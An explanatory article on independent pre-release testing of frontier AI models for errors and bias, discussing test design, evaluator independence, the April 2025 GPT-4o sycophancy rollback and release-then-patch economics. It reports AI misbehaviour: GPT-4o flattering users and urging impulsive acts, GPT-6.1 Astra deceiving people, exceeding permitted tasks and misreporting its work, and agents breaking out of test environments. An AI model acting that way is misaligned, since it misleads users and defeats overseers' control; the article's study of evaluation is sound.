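# Independent evaluation of frontier AI models for errors and bias before release

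## What is tested before an AI model is released, and by whom

Independent pre-release evaluation is the testing of an AI model, or of a product built on one, by people outside the company that made it, before the public can use it. It mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer through chatbots. These companies run most pre-release tests themselves but invite some outsiders to test too, mainly for severe dangers such as help with weapons or hacking. Outside researchers mostly encounter everyday faults, such as bad medical advice or answers that shift with a user's politics, only after release.

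### From training to release

A large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns from an enormous body of text. Engineers then train it further so that it behaves as an assistant. Along the way they save copies, known as checkpoints or snapshots. They also make variants on purpose, such as a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which lets testers see what the model could do if someone got around them. A result from one copy may not hold for another. For that reason Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses the final snapshots unless it notes otherwise. (A system card is the report a company publishes about a model's tests and risks, usually at release.)

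The company then runs its own tests. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, testers in most evaluations give the model a set of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the process to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting, followed by a decision on whether to release. Some fixes are made late and do not change the model itself. Shortly before the launch of Fable 5.1, Anthropic changed its chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions it places before every conversation, after its reviewers noticed that the model sometimes described self-harm as a way of coping that brings relief. The new wording reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

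A developer can release the same model with different safeguards and levels of access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards around cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic announced version 5.2 on November 9, 2026, only ten weeks after it published the system card for version 5.1 on September 1.

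An outside evaluator could step in at several stages of this sequence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists four: the model before release, a product built on it, a deployment in a specific setting, and the system once people are using it. The earlier the evaluator steps in, the more the company can still change. If a checkpoint has a fault, the company can train the model further. If the model is nearly final, the company can still change its instructions, add filters or delay the release. The company can also fix a fault after general release, and often has commercial reasons to release first, but by then some people will have acted on the bad answers.

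### What counts as an error, and what counts as a bias

An error is an answer that is false, unsafe or inappropriate by a standard fixed before the test. For example, a chatbot might promise a distressed person who is afraid to phone a crisis line that the line will never contact emergency services. The promise is false, because some crisis lines do so when they think a life is in immediate danger, and the person may rely on it in a crisis. Anthropic's reviewers looked for this error and considered it an improvement that Mythos 5.1 made no such promise.

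The standard has to be set before grading because a grader who decides afterwards can excuse nearly anything. It also matters who sets it. Anthropic describes substitutes for self-harm, such as holding ice cubes, as clinically contested, and treats it as a fault when a model suggests them. If clinicians disagree about a technique, a company that scores answers about it takes a side in their dispute, whether or not that side is right.

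A bias is a systematic difference in answers between groups or viewpoints that the facts do not justify. A single answer cannot show bias, so testers compare answers to paired prompts. Anthropic's test of political even-handedness uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that present opposing ideological perspectives on 150 topics. For example, one prompt might ask for an essay in favour of stricter immigration rules and its partner for an essay against them. If the model writes a full essay for one side and a hedged paragraph for the other, the difference could be chance, but it is a bias if the same side gets the worse answer in pair after pair. Anthropic also uses the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering to measure demographic bias.

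The definition allows differences that the facts of the case justify. For example, advice about chest pain may differ between a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old, but it should not differ between two patients whose records match except for the surname.

### Why the model, the product and the update each need a test

Users usually reach a model through a product, which adds a system prompt, filters and sometimes search or memory. Software developers can reach the model more directly through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send it requests.

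The same model can behave differently through an API than in the company's own chatbot, as results in Anthropic's system card show. The company's policy experts wrote profiles of users in conversations about suicide and self-harm, another Claude model played those users over many turns, and graders checked whether the tested model, Fable 5.1, behaved appropriately throughout. It did so in 60% of conversations (±14 points) through the API without a system prompt, and in 94% (±7 points) on claude.ai. An evaluator with only API access would have reported a serious problem that most claude.ai users would never encounter, while one with access only to claude.ai would have missed a problem that developers of other apps need to know about.

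The form of the test matters as much. When Anthropic sent single messages on the same subject through the API, 99.3% of the responses were harmless. The two scores are not fully comparable, because one counts single replies and the other whole conversations, but testing only single replies would have found almost no problems.

Singapore's AI safety institute advises evaluators to access a system the way its users do and to copy real operating conditions. Still, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is hard to make sure results apply much beyond the test settings.

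Test results for one model may not hold after an update, because a newer model can be worse at particular things. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.7% of harmful single requests through the API across seven languages, compared with 96.3% for the company's previous release, Claude Opus 5. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want each finding to apply to a stated version and use, with a new review when either changes. However, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that at the end of 2025 outside assessments were one-off snapshots, and companies frequently updated their systems without giving outsiders access to assess them again. They say a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

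### Kinds of outside involvement

"External testing" in a system card can refer to very different arrangements. The table sorts them by how much the outside tester decides, though some agreements fall between two rows.

| Outsider | Who designs the test | Who pays | Who decides what the public reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid expert raters | Mostly the company | The company | The company |
| Invited testers | The testers, within the company's brief | The company, or nobody | The company |
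| Partners in a joint study | Both sides | Depends on the agreement | Both sides |
| Contracted evaluators | The evaluator, within an agreed scope | The company, in money or free use of the model | The evaluator, subject to company review |
| Evaluators with their own funds and a free right to publish | The evaluator | Grants, universities or public money | The evaluator |

Raters supply judgements, and the company decides how to use them. Anthropic hires workers through data platforms to choose between answers, assess safety and attack the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes specialists trying the model on tasks from their own field and recording their judgements in structured surveys. Invited testers often do red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model fail. They may find faults that no one at the company had thought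 of, but the company still chooses which to fix and which to report.

Joint studies are the hardest to judge from the outside, since shared authorship can hide an unequal division of work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a 2025 joint exercise among government institutes. Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and co-authored the report. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no document shows Kenya running a model. It is therefore unclear whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation by itself.

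Contracted evaluators apply their own methods, but how freely they can work depends on the contract. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment or free use of its models, never makes payment depend on the results, and has them sign non-disclosure agreements. It also reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. In the contract excerpts it released, confidential information includes the outputs of any version or snapshot not yet available to the public. Evidence of a fault in one checkpoint can therefore stay confidential after launch if the company releases a different checkpoint. Several assessors have nevertheless published full reports after OpenAI's review.

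Evaluators with their own funding are more independent of AI companies, but not completely. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, takes no payment from AI companies. It disclosed in a report cited by NPR that access to unreleased models and free computing still give it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

### What makes an evaluator independent

An independent evaluator is a tester outside the company who chooses the methods, reaches the conclusions and can publish them without the company's approval. The raters and invited testers do not meet this definition, and a contracted evaluator meets it only if the company gives up its right to approve the report. The definition is stricter than common usage and stricter than the purpose the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives for third-party assessments. The Forum says they can serve to confirm a company's evaluations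 or claims. An evaluator who only confirms claims cannot examine subjects on which the company has made none.

The condition people raise most often concerns money. In September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter setting minimum terms for evaluators working inside AI companies, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Under these terms, a frontier company may pay for an evaluation, but it should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings. Kalkar and colleagues doubt that any arrangement companies set up themselves is enough, because the company controls the terms whether the evaluator is invited or paid.

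The most concrete rules on method and publication come from evaluators themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has a standard called AEF-1 that covers access and resources, conflicts of interest, control of the analysis, and openness about methods. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, has published its own version of these rules. It decides how to run the assessment and writes its own report. The developer sees the report first and may flag confidential business information for removal, but cannot remove a result for being unfavourable. If a removal affects the conclusions, SecureBio tells the reader.

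Companies and evaluators still dispute how far confidentiality should extend. In October 2026, OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of evaluators' reports and only redacted confidential information, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. This rule is looser than the one in its 2025 contract excerpts.

Adan and colleagues add that the evaluator must have the means to run the tests, repeat them and continue testing over time. For example, a university group with full freedom to publish still cannot check a version released in July if its grant ends in June.

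Evaluators have two main kinds of access to a model. Some can only send prompts and read answers through the ordinary interface, as any user would. Others can also examine the model's parameters, the computations behind an answer, or company records about its training. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators have only the ordinary interface, and that only a select few get it early.

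Sending a model prompts and reading its answers is often enough to test for errors and biases, since the harm lies in the answer that the user reads. Access to the model's internals can help explain why it treats two patients differently, but an evaluator can establish that it does so with enough matched prompts. Before release, however, such an evaluator lacks permission to start testing.

### Errors and biases versus dangerous capabilities

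Tests for dangerous capabilities check whether a model could seriously help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it could escape human control. Because a high score indicates danger, evaluators want to test the model at its strongest, and SecureBio requests snapshots without safety filters for this reason. Tests for errors and biases check whether people who ask for help in good faith get worse answers than they should. These tests require the product as users will get it, with every filter and instruction in place, and someone who knows the right answer, such as a physician, a lawyer or a native speaker. Since the two kinds of test need different staff and different copies of the model, a company can allow outsiders to do one but not the other.

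Outside evaluators given access before release have mainly tested for dangerous capabilities. The independent evaluations that OpenAI describes cover biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming, where a model deceives the people in charge of it. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, but outside evaluators used under its compliance framework informed its judgements of systemic risk and its decision to launch. For version 5.2, the outside testers were the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues found that plans for licensed outside verifiers also mostly concern catastrophic risks in the model itself, and that little work exists on how to check for the more common harms that appear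 when people use it.

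## Why companies release first and repair later: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Outsiders with early access mostly test for severe dangers, so the company alone usually decides whether a model's everyday answers are good enough to release. OpenAI has described one such decision in unusual detail. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

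### What the update changed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. OpenAI's engineers try many small training changes separately, combine them in a single model, and then test that model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of fresher data, user feedback and memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29, 2025) describes the update as an attempt to make the default personality feel more intuitive and work better across many tasks.

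The feedback mattered because OpenAI used it to train the model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it. In April OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer to the better one.

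An example with invented numbers shows why the weight of each signal matters. Suppose a user asks for help with a furious resignation letter. A candid answer that advises waiting a day scores 8 on the established signals and 4 on user approval, while an answer that cheers the user on scores 5 and 9. If approval counts for 10% of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.6 to 5.4. If approval counts for half, the cheering answer wins by 7 to 6, and training pushes the model towards it. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes its combined changes had this kind of effect by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

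OpenAI found that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledged that this could endanger people's mental health. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* describes sycophancy as a model tailoring its answers to look preferable to the people who judge them, without making the answers better. These answers were errors by OpenAI's own standard, because its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy before anyone tested the update.

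### What the tests showed, and which test was missing

OpenAI first ran offline tests, which use stored sets of questions and no live users. These covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI also ran safety tests that could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. It measured false statements and deception too, but mainly to track progress over time.

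OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version. These users seemed to like the update.

Before each launch, experienced OpenAI staff spend a good deal of time talking to the new model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of these expert testers said that the April update's behaviour felt slightly off. But sycophancy was not on the list of things to look for, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

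OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while, and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this work had become part of the checks before a launch. A simple test could ask the model each question twice, once neutrally and once with the user stating a wrong opinion, and count how often the model changes its answer to match that opinion.

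OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test scores and happy trial users against a few subjective warnings. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the user trial over the experts.

The user trial was poor evidence on this point because OpenAI had relied partly on users' ratings both to train the model and to judge it. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test of approval whether or not its advice is good. The experts were applying a different standard, so even their vague unease was evidence that the trial could not provide. But the warning must have been less clear at the time than it is in hindsight. People who try a new version every ten weeks may often feel that something is off, and OpenAI's account gives no count of earlier launches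 where such doubts proved unfounded.

OpenAI mentioned no outside evaluator in its account of these checks. The company used external red teaming only for frontier models and risky new kinds of product, and published system cards only for big launches. It expected this update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance.

### How OpenAI withdrew it

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and it reached all users on Friday. The company monitored usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

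OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over behavioural problems such as false statements, deception or personality issues, even when user trials looked good. It also said it would let volunteers try some models before general release, announce small updates and explain their known limitations. These measures bring more users into testing, but the company still chooses the tests and decides whether to launch.

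### Why it can pay to fix a product later

Software companies relied on cheap repairs long before chatbots existed. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a company that decides when to release a program and how much to spend on repairing it afterwards. More work before release removes bugs but delays sales. After release, the company can issue patches, which correct faults in copies people already use.

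Nearly all of a patch's cost is in writing it, since sending it to one more customer costs almost nothing. A patch that costs $1 million to write, for example, works out to $100 per customer for a company with 10,000 customers, but only 10 cents for a company with 10 million. Delaying a release costs more in a larger market because more sales have to wait. A larger market therefore gives the company a reason to release earlier, with more bugs, and to patch later. Arora and colleagues also found that early release and investment in patching reinforce each other, because a company that invests more in patching can enter the market earlier.

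Unlike a software company, a carmaker that recalls a faulty brake pays for each car it repairs, so a larger market does not make the repair cheaper per car. In the published 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, market size has no effect on the quality of physical goods. At comparable costs, a software monopolist releases its product with more bugs than a monopolist selling physical goods, but spends more on support afterwards.

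Early release is not necessarily bad for customers. In the same model, the software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is probably because a monopolist sells to fewer people than it could, and so gains less from a repair that serves every customer. A program with some bugs can be worth more to people today than a better one next year, provided that the patches come and the bugs do little damage in the meantime. Anyone who objects to releasing chatbots first and patching them later therefore has to show something more, such as damage that a patch cannot undo or that the company does not pay for.

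ChatGPT fits the conditions for early release unusually well. It has an enormous market, and because OpenAI runs the model on servers it controls, a repair reaches every user without anyone having to install it. *Patching the Cloud* (2015), which compares hosted software with programs that customers run themselves, finds that the host's most profitable course is to release earlier, with more defects, and to fix a smaller share of them, even though the host bears more of the cost of those defects.

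Early release has another attraction, which is that users find faults for free. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, put this into a formula. If a program has *B* faults when the company could first release it, and people have found *D* of them so far, then new faults come to light at the rate

*r* × (*B* − *D*).

Before release, *r* depends on the company's own testers. After release, it is the number of users multiplied by the share who report faults and by how much each reporter contributes. As the number of users grows, they can find faults far faster than any team of testers. The browser maker Mozilla, for example, was receiving 2.5 million crash reports a day by 2010.

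The formula also shows where chatbots differ from browsers. A browser can report a crash automatically, but a chatbot that confidently gives a false answer does not crash, and a user who believes the answer has nothing to report. The share of users who report the fault is then close to zero, so even 500 million users may produce few reports. With the GPT-4o update, the feedback could even mislead OpenAI, because some users gave a thumbs-up to answers that OpenAI should have corrected.

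Early release also hurts the company. August and Niculescu's model includes lost goodwill, which grows with both the number of remaining faults and the number of users. A fault found while there are few users therefore hurts the company much less than one that remains until millions have encountered it. In some circumstances, a company whose users report more faults should release later.

### Who pays for the faults

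A company may release a model even when waiting would be better overall. Suppose, as an invented example, that another week of testing would cost the company $10 million and prevent $40 million of harm to users, of which the company would bear 10% through lost customers, refunds and legal claims. Waiting would save the company $4 million but cost it $10 million, so it releases the model now and is $6 million better off. Users bear the other $36 million of harm. Waiting would have left the company and its users $30 million better off in total.

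The company waits only if its share of the harm exceeds the cost of testing divided by the harm that testing prevents, which is 25% here. Early release would be better for everyone together if the company would spot and repair the fault on the first day, because the week of testing would then prevent only $8 million of harm, less than it costs. Early release would also be better if the model were so useful that its users would lose more than $30 million by waiting a week for it. A defender of release-then-patch has to believe that one of these conditions usually holds.

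The company bears little of the harm, for several reasons. Purdue University's lecture notes *Market failure of secure software* list reasons why sellers underinvest in security: they face no liability, a patch needs no expensive recall, and customers cannot measure security and so cannot pay more for it. Everyday chatbot errors raise the same difficulties. Someone who receives bad medical advice has to notice that it was bad, connect it to what happened afterwards, and show that a different answer would have changed the outcome. Few people can do this, whatever the law allows them to claim.

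Users recognised the sycophancy within days and complained in public, so OpenAI had a strong reason to act quickly. A company has much less reason to hurry over a bias, which is harder for users to spot. If a chatbot tells a patient to stay at home, that patient does not see what it told another patient with the same symptoms, and so cannot know that the answers differ. Even if users reported every fault they noticed, the company might never hear about such a bias.

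Public authorities can make the company bear more of the consequences of a flawed release. In September 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, Florida's attorney general asked a state court to bar the company from training new models without independent oversight, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It is harder to imagine such a petition over a less conspicuous failure, such as a chatbot giving slightly worse advice to some of its users.

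### How rivalry shortens the time for tests

Competition makes waiting more expensive. Suppose that in the example above a rival is about to launch, and a week's delay would also lose the company $15 million worth of customers. Waiting would then cost the company $25 million, so testing would pay only if it bore more than 62.5% of the harm. The company loses the whole $15 million, but society loses less because those customers still get a chatbot from someone else. Arora and colleagues reached a similar result when they added a second seller to their model. The firm with the more valuable product releases it earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, then invests more in patching.

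On April 11, 2025, two weeks before the GPT-4o update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release in 2023. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to release faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One tester called the shorter schedule "reckless", City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported.

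OpenAI disputed the criticism. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI cited the time saved by automated tests. A former employee also objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then kept developing the model. The company replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the versions it released.

Software can now run in hours some tests that once took people weeks, so a shorter test period need not mean a worse test. But physicians still need about as long to grade answers by hand, and outside groups still need about as long to agree on a standard, recruit experts and learn how the product works. If a company cuts testing to a few days, its own automated tests can still finish in time, but a careful study by outside clinicians probably cannot. The Financial Times report mainly concerned tests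 for dangers such as biological weapons, the tests companies have made the most promises about. There is no obvious reason why tests for everyday errors would get more time.

In September 2026 The New York Times reported similar pressure at OpenAI, where two employees had warned executives that the company was not monitoring new models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to DT Next's reprint of the story, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. A spokesperson said that OpenAI took such concerns seriously and had slowed some of its development. The employees were worried about security, not wrong answers, but the same launch date limits the time to check for both.

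Competition can also weaken written commitments. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop developing and releasing a model if tests showed it could cross certain danger thresholds. In February 2026 it dropped that promise for cases where a competitor had already released a similar system, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*. Anthropic cited the pace of AI progress and the lack of federal regulation, and a spokesperson said the company had always expected to revise the policy. If competition can weaken a public promise about severe dangers, it can more easily cut short a week of extra testing for ordinary errors, which few outsiders would know about.

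By September 2026, model releases had become very frequent. Ten leading Chinese companies launched 16 models that month, and the main American companies launched or updated 10 to 12, according to NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On*. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations that could reach trillions of dollars.

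Still, companies do sometimes hold a model back, even when they are racing competitors. In the same month OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding in its own tests that the model deceived people more often than its predecessor and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI was under intense scrutiny at the time for the security failures of its agents, so a bad release would have harmed it far more than usual. The decision was also the company's own, and Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects to letting the companies racing to ship products decide whether those products are safe.

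### The argument that some failures appear only in use

OpenAI has a reason beyond cost and competition for this practice. Under its principle of iterative deployment, it releases a series of gradually stronger systems and learns from each. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company explains that it once expected a sudden leap from toy systems to world-changing ones. Great caution with early systems then made sense as practice for later ones, and OpenAI held back GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It now expects progress to be continuous, so it considers the problems of the current system the best guide to those of the next, and believes people can discover them only by using it. It also argues that gradual release gives society time to adapt and lets people benefit sooner.

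The argument has merit because some failures are too rare for ordinary tests to catch reliably. If a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of finding it. But if 500 million users each have one conversation in a week, about 5,000 of them will encounter it. Other failures depend on circumstances that nobody thought to reproduce. August and Niculescu note that software testers often cannot reproduce a customer's error even with the same input, because the cause lies in the customer's own system.

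People also change how they use a product. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons from April 2025 was that users had started to turn to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. Tests written in early 2024 might reasonably have given little space to such conversations. An overly agreeable assistant is mostly an annoyance to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, but it can be dangerous for someone deciding whether to leave a marriage or stop a treatment.

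However, the GPT-4o update is a weak example of a failure that only public use could reveal. OpenAI knew about the risk of sycophancy, its own rules discouraged it, and some of its testers sensed that something was wrong. Public use showed how bad the problem was, but OpenAI could have built a test for it before the launch. The argument for iterative deployment is strongest for faults that nobody has thought of, and it does not justify skipping a test for a fault the company has already discussed.

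A company can learn from use without giving a model to everyone at once. It can begin with its own staff, then add volunteers, and then a small share of the public. OpenAI wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a new model had revealed failures that its tests had missed, and it took this as further support for iterative deployment. But it learned from those failures before any general release. What a small trial can reveal depends on what the company measures. The April 2025 update went through such a trial and passed because the trial mainly recorded whether people liked the answers. If physicians or counsellors had read a sample of the conversations, the same trial might have exposed the problem.

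Testing a new model on past conversations can expose it to some of the variety of real use before release. OpenAI researchers have tested a method that does this to estimate how often a model will misbehave after release. They applied it to four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and 20 categories of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before they could see any real usage data, which is a stricter test than explaining known results afterwards. The predictions held up well, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

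This method weakens the argument that only public release can show how a model behaves with real users. However, conversations with an older model cannot include uses that began only after the new one came out. The method also requires a very large store of private conversations, which the company has but an outside evaluator normally does not.

Finally, learning from use works best when users know there is something to look for. OpenAI did not announce the April update and, as it later admitted, gave too little information about the changes in its release notes. Users who noticed that ChatGPT had become more enthusiastic about their ideas could not easily tell whether this was because the model had changed.

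### Where repair does not work

Fixing a model does not undo the harm caused by its earlier answers. The faulty GPT-4o update was fully live for about three days before OpenAI began to restore the old version. If someone quit a job that weekend because ChatGPT had praised the plan, Monday's rollback did not reverse that decision, and the person might not even have learned that the advice came from a faulty version. Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes an estimate of how many people acted on bad answers, and it would be hard to find out. This affects the economics of releasing first, because a seller of office software can often make up for a bug by fixing it quickly, while a few days of bad medical or emotional advice can do permanent harm.

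To patch a model for everyone, a company must also control the copies in use. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for all users because it ran the model itself. Some companies instead publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who downloads them can run and modify the model independently. If such a model turns out to treat some patients worse than others, the company can publish a better version, but it cannot replace the copies people have already downloaded. People can be slow to update software when the choice is theirs. In 2017 the WannaCry attack struck more than 200,000 computers two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw. Tests before release therefore matter more for models with downloadable weights, because the company may have no effective way to repair the copies afterwards.

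A repair can also cause new faults. The April update was meant to improve the model, and each change had looked beneficial separately, but the faults appeared when OpenAI combined them. GPT-6.1 Astra had a similar problem. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI had made progress on what it calls "model laziness", where a model stops before it has finished a task. But the new model was also more willing to continue without asking permission, and less reliable when it explained what it had done. Testing only whether it finished tasks would have shown just the improvement. OpenAI found the new faults before launch because it also tested for honesty and for staying within the limits that users set.

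## The case for outside evaluators before release, and the objections

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, and a better internal test might have stopped the GPT-4o update too. Advocates of outside evaluation before release therefore have to show that outsiders would find faults the company would miss or play down, and that finding them early is worth the delay.

The arguments for using outside evaluators are that a company has a stake in the result when it judges its own product, and that clinicians and social scientists may recognise failures that engineers overlook. The arguments for involving them before release are that users otherwise bear the errors while researchers prepare their studies, and that early access could remove obstacles researchers face when they start after release.

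The objections also divide into those about timing and those about independence. On timing, critics say that waiting withholds benefits, that academics are slow, and that tests before release do not resemble real use. These objections would apply equally to a long test by the company itself. On independence, critics worry that evaluators may come to depend on the company, a concern that also applies after release.

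### The company judges its own product

A company that tests its own model chooses the questions, sets the standard for a good answer and decides which results to publish. These choices can produce a flattering result even if the company is honest, as happened with a hospital prediction tool that predates today's chatbots.

Epic Systems sells electronic record software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a model that estimates, every 15 minutes, a patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model's scores against the records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December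 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays.

The standard measure for such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it gives a random patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a random patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one alert in eight concerned a patient with sepsis. An alert could have helped most when doctors had not given a sepsis patient antibiotics in time, but the model identified just 183 such patients.

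The gap came largely from the definition of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Under that definition, a score can count as a correct prediction even if a doctor has already noticed the sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and left out scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

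One hospital system's result may not hold elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the same model have produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic's best figure was therefore achievable in at least one test, but a hospital that relied on Epic's information sheet had no way to know how much the figure depended on the definition and the patients.

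Companies that make general-purpose models are also selective about what they report. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 sources published after release, mostly by outsiders. It scored how much detail each gave on seven subjects, including bias, unequal performance between groups, privacy and environmental costs, from 0 (no evaluation described) to 3 (enough detail to understand the test and its context). The developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

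That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers found outside studies by searching for each subject, so a paper about bias contains details about bias, while a general release report scores zero on every subject it omits. The scores also measure how much a report discloses, not how good the test was.

The trend among the developers' own reports is more informative, because it compares reports of the same kind. Their average score for bias fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the following quarter. Some quarters include only a few models, so the averages fluctuate. But Reuel and colleagues also saw a decline within individual companies. Meta described its bias tests well for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release, and the reports of Google and Anthropic followed similar trends.

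The researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One, at a for-profit company, said that bias was not a priority at the time and that the company downplayed it because of the political climate. The same person said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews are too few to show how common this attitude is, but it fits the study's finding that developers report most consistently on sensitive content such as hate speech. A bias that appears only across thousands of answers can't be captured in an embarrassing screenshot the way a hateful answer can.

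### What clinicians and social scientists can see

The clearest example of a fault that a conventional test would miss comes from an algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. Tools of this type score about 200 million Americans each year, according to industry estimates. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They had each patient's score and medical records, so they could check whether patients with the same score were equally ill.

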